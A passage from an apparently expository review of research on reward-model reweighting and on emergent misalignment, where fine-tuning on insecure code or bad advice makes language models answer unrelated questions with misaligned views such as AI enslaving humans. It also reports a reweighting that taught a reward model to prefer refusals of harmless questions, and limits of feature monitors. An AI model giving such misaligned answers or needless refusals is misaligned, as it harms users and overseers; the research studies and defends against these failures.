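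The version with three losses lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy comparisons in one area of RM-Bench. This area covers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right answer is to help.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights and found 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a helpful answer to a refusal less than half as long. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of the 2,112 had negative weights. The formula, which was meant to reduce the preference for length, had partly trained the model to prefer refusals.

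To test this explanation, they set the weights of those pairs back to 1 and trained again. Accuracy on the harmless questions recovered to 83.0%, which removed about two-thirds of the damage but left the rest unexplained. The improvement on Hard comparisons was slightly larger than before. This is stronger evidence than a high influence score, because it comes from changing the weights of the suspected examples and measuring the retrained model. Using 15 losses avoided nearly all of the damage, with a fall of only 1.7 points, but reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

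The evidence that the method generalises is more limited. Wang and colleagues took both the target and the main test from RM-Bench, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither test is fully independent. The weights also changed too much for the linear formula to guarantee the result. For example, the target included a lower loss on Normal comparisons, but accuracy on them fell by 1.5 points.

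### What the reweighting costs

Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target requires another full training run. SteerRM, an existing method, needs no retraining because it suppresses features linked to formatting while the model runs. Its best reported gain on Hard comparisons was 10.3 points in its main setup, and 13.2 points when its developers used examples from RM-Bench to choose the features. These gains were measured on other reward models, so the comparison is only approximate.

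Developers can compute the three-loss weights once and reuse them for several models. The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version and by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, while SteerRM gained 9.2 points on a reward model based on Llama.

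Collecting better data can achieve much more than reweighting. One project curated 26 million preference pairs and produced a reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, that got 86.5% of the Hard comparisons right. Reweighting is therefore most attractive to a developer who can't collect more preferences, has several related models to train, and can check each new model for side effects.

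## One failure explained in both ways

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Some explain it by features inside the fine-tuned model and others by the loss surface, so it is a good case for comparing the two kinds of explanation.

### The insecure-code experiment

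Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

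In two controls, a model fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned, and so did one fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. The effect therefore depends both on the code being insecure and on whether the user asked for it to be.

Most later studies use the same eight questions and a similar scoring method. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsensical answers.

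### Features associated with a bad persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of its middle layer into 2.1 million features. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and record each feature's average activation.
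2. Keep 1,000 features whose activation rose the most.
3. Add a multiple of each feature's direction to the original model's activations, which is called *steering*, and check whether the answers become misaligned.
4. Read the texts that most strongly activate the features with the largest effects.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several other features responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

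*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Steering a single feature in the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate to 62% without any harmful fine-tuning. Steering could also lower the rate in misaligned models to about 1%. Steering features chosen at random from the 200 that had risen most during fine-tuning had almost no effect, so the results don't come from disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction.

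These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answers. But a feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily the one through which fine-tuning caused it. Vetter and colleagues found that how much a feature rose did not predict how much misalignment it could induce. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that induced the most misalignment did not reliably restore good behaviour.

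Fine-tuning also weakens useful features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a feature for acting as an assistant had the largest drop in activation compared with control models. Strengthening this feature brought the misalignment score below 1%.

### Why training did not choose the narrow behaviour

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many personas during pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens the bad ones because they make the bad training answers more probable. This explains how a broad change can fit the data. But a narrow change, such as writing insecure code only when asked for code, would also fit, since the fine-tuning data contain no questions about ruling the world.

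Suppose a model has two parameters, a general tendency g to give bad answers and a habit n of giving bad medical answers, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice can strengthen either one. The badness of an answer is 3g + n on medical questions and 3g on all others. The factor of 3 represents a feature that pretraining has already built, so a small change in g has a large effect. If the training answers have a badness of 1, the loss is ½(3g + n − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the line 3g + n = 1.

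| Solution | g | n | Badness on medical questions | Badness elsewhere | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| General | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

A researcher who studied the last model could find that g had grown and that setting it back to zero makes the answers to other questions harmless. That corresponds to the steering experiments. To explain why g grew more than n, the researcher would need the slopes of the loss at the start, which are three times as large in g as in n.

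### Training a narrow solution on purpose

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, found that a real language model could learn the narrow behaviour, but only after they added a penalty to the loss. The penalty was the KL divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and original models outside the narrow domain. In the two-parameter model, a penalty of ½(3g)² has the same effect. The total loss is then zero only at g = 0 and n = 1, so training has to reach the narrow solution.

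They then compared narrow and general solutions to the same task. The general solution reached a lower training loss. It was also more efficient, reaching a given loss with a smaller change in the parameters, and more stable, since its loss rose less when they perturbed the parameters. So a narrow solution exists, but the loss surface favours the general one.

Efficiency is the more convincing part of this explanation. Fine-tuning starts from no change, and in the two-parameter model it ends at the smallest change that fits the data. It is less certain that stability affects which solution training reaches. In the two-parameter model, the curvature is the same all along the line of solutions, yet gradient descent still favours the general tendency. Random batches might push a large model towards the more stable solution, but the comparison of solutions doesn't test this.

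Both measures also depend on how one writes the parameters. Many of these studies use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two small trained matrices. Multiplying one of these matrices by a constant and dividing the other by it can change both measures without changing the model's answers, as with an attention head's query and key matrices. A fair comparison has to use the product or give both solutions the same scale.

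The factor of 3 may connect the two explanations. If pretraining has already built a feature for bad characters, strengthening it takes less change than learning a new rule about when to misbehave. The steering results support this, since features that existed before the harmful fine-tuning could produce misaligned answers. They don't prove it, because nobody has shown that removing such a feature before fine-tuning makes the narrow solution the easier one to learn.

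### Looking for other solutions without a penalty

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different learning-rate schedules could lead to a better-aligned solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other.

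With only 24 test questions, one run appeared to beat another by 16 points out of 100. With 320 questions, the largest such gap in alignment was 1.5 points, so the 16-point gap was mostly noise. Across the schedules, runs with lower training loss were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on the 320 questions.

This fits the claim that ordinary training leads to the general solution. But a run that has learned more from the bad examples will usually have both a lower loss and worse behaviour, whatever other solutions exist. Zhang and colleagues add that their runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment. They left measuring sharpness to future work, so their results don't test the stability claim.

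### The safety basin along the insecure-code direction

In an appendix to their study of basins in language models, Chen and colleagues offer another explanation based on the loss surface. They computed the gradient on Betley's insecure code and on the secure code, then moved the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B along each direction. The basin was much narrower in the insecure direction on AdvBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, but similarly wide in both directions on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They conclude that insecure code pushes the model out of its safety basin but leaves it inside its capability basin, which would make it both capable and misaligned.

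The result shows that the two datasets push the parameters in directions that affect safety differently. It doesn't explain what determines whether a model becomes narrowly or generally misaligned, because that requires comparing two solutions to the same data. The gradient also gives only the initial direction of training, which may change during a real run.

The safety test is also a problem, because emergent misalignment mainly concerns harmful answers to harmless questions, while AdvBench measures responses to harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in a larger Qwen model but saw no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a test that also uses harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as related but distinct failures. The basin result is therefore better evidence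 about refusals than about emergent misalignment. Repeating the plot with Betley's questions would test the claim more directly.

### Answer length and apparent recovery

Rao and colleagues also tested whether a misaligned model can recover. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the recovery looked strong, because about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

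The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. They conclude that the difference in length largely explained the rapid recovery. The first round of risky advice still caused misalignment, so this criticism applies mainly to claims about recovery.

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The bad behaviour became rare on the test questions, but these scores don't measure whether the model would become misaligned again if it were trained on more bad data.

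Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA parameters, which Turner and colleagues had linked in 2025 to the onset of misalignment. They found one near step 200 of the first round, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and later rounds showed only repeated oscillations. A turn in the path therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a model is becoming misaligned. This doesn't contradict Soligo's comparison, which concerns where training can end, not how suddenly it gets there.

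### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged its activations. For each of 822 other prompts, they measured the cosine distance between its activation and this average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to receive more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

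This figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the result for the layer with the strongest correlation. In three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives more opportunity for a harmful answer.

The format of the data also made a large difference. For example, Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks with the same content. Across their models and datasets, changing the format cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%.

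This limits Soligo's explanation but doesn't refute it. Changing the data's format changes the loss surface, which can change the advantage of the general solution. If the factor in the two-parameter model were 1 instead of 3, gradient descent would end at g = n = 0.5, and the badness on other questions would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. So "general misalignment is easy" is a claim about a model together with a dataset, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each new format.

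Format also affects the directions inside the model. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Li and colleagues then removed directions from the model fine-tuned on medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
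| From the insecure-code model | 15.3% |

Removing the model's own direction worked, which is consistent with the idea that a direction inside a particular model controls its misalignment. But this test rules out a single misalignment direction shared by all such models.

### How much is left of the persona

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a general evil persona.

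Olmo was an exception to the average result. Its correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so distance did not distinguish the two. The comparison is good evidence against a bad persona that switches on equally for all prompts, but it doesn't rule out a persona feature that fine-tuning strengthens most on prompts like the training data. One could test this by measuring whether the toxic persona feature is more active on prompts closer to the training data.

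The origin of the persona features is less clear. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the misalignment features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. So either the question-and-answer structure or the phrasing of machine-written text must matter.

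An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that machine-written phrasing isn't essential for broad misalignment. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions with human answers from a public forum, and the models became broadly misaligned. The worst-rated answers caused more misalignment than the best-rated ones, but even the best-rated answers caused some. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to strengthen a toxic persona, so some of the measured misalignment may instead be a general loss of earlier safety training.

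The scores are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Small changes in wording also affect the scores. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, the harmfulness scores for versions of the same question spread over 52 to 74 points on average. Comparing each fine-tuned model with one trained on good answers in the same format helps separate the effect of bad content from these other influences.

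### What a developer would do

The persona explanation gives developers a reason to watch internal features during fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially when 5% of the data were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A developer who saw the activation rise could inspect the data before misalignment appeared. If the model were already in use, steering could reduce the misalignment while the developer prepared a better version, as long as tests showed that the answers stayed coherent.

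A monitor that detects nothing is weaker evidence. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained models with about a billion parameters to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations. They varied the training method but kept the habits about equally frequent. The training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could find a habit, and habits were often much harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful signal. These were small models with benign habits, but the results are a reason not to rely on a feature monitor alone.

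The loss-surface explanation suggests changing what training rewards by adding a KL penalty on ordinary prompts, so that broad changes to the model increase the loss. A new learning-rate schedule is unlikely to help, judging by Zhang and colleagues' runs. With a perfect penalty, a model fine-tuned on insecure code would answer ordinary questions well but still write insecure code, so the developer also has to remove or correct the bad examples.

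Correct examples from another domain are not a full substitute for correct examples from the original one. After Wang and colleagues repaired their insecure-code model, the version trained on correct health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the version trained on secure code. A developer repairing such a model should use correct answers from the original domain that are about as long as the bad ones. The developer should then test the repaired model on coding tasks and on several hundred general questions, including some that resemble the fine-tuning data.
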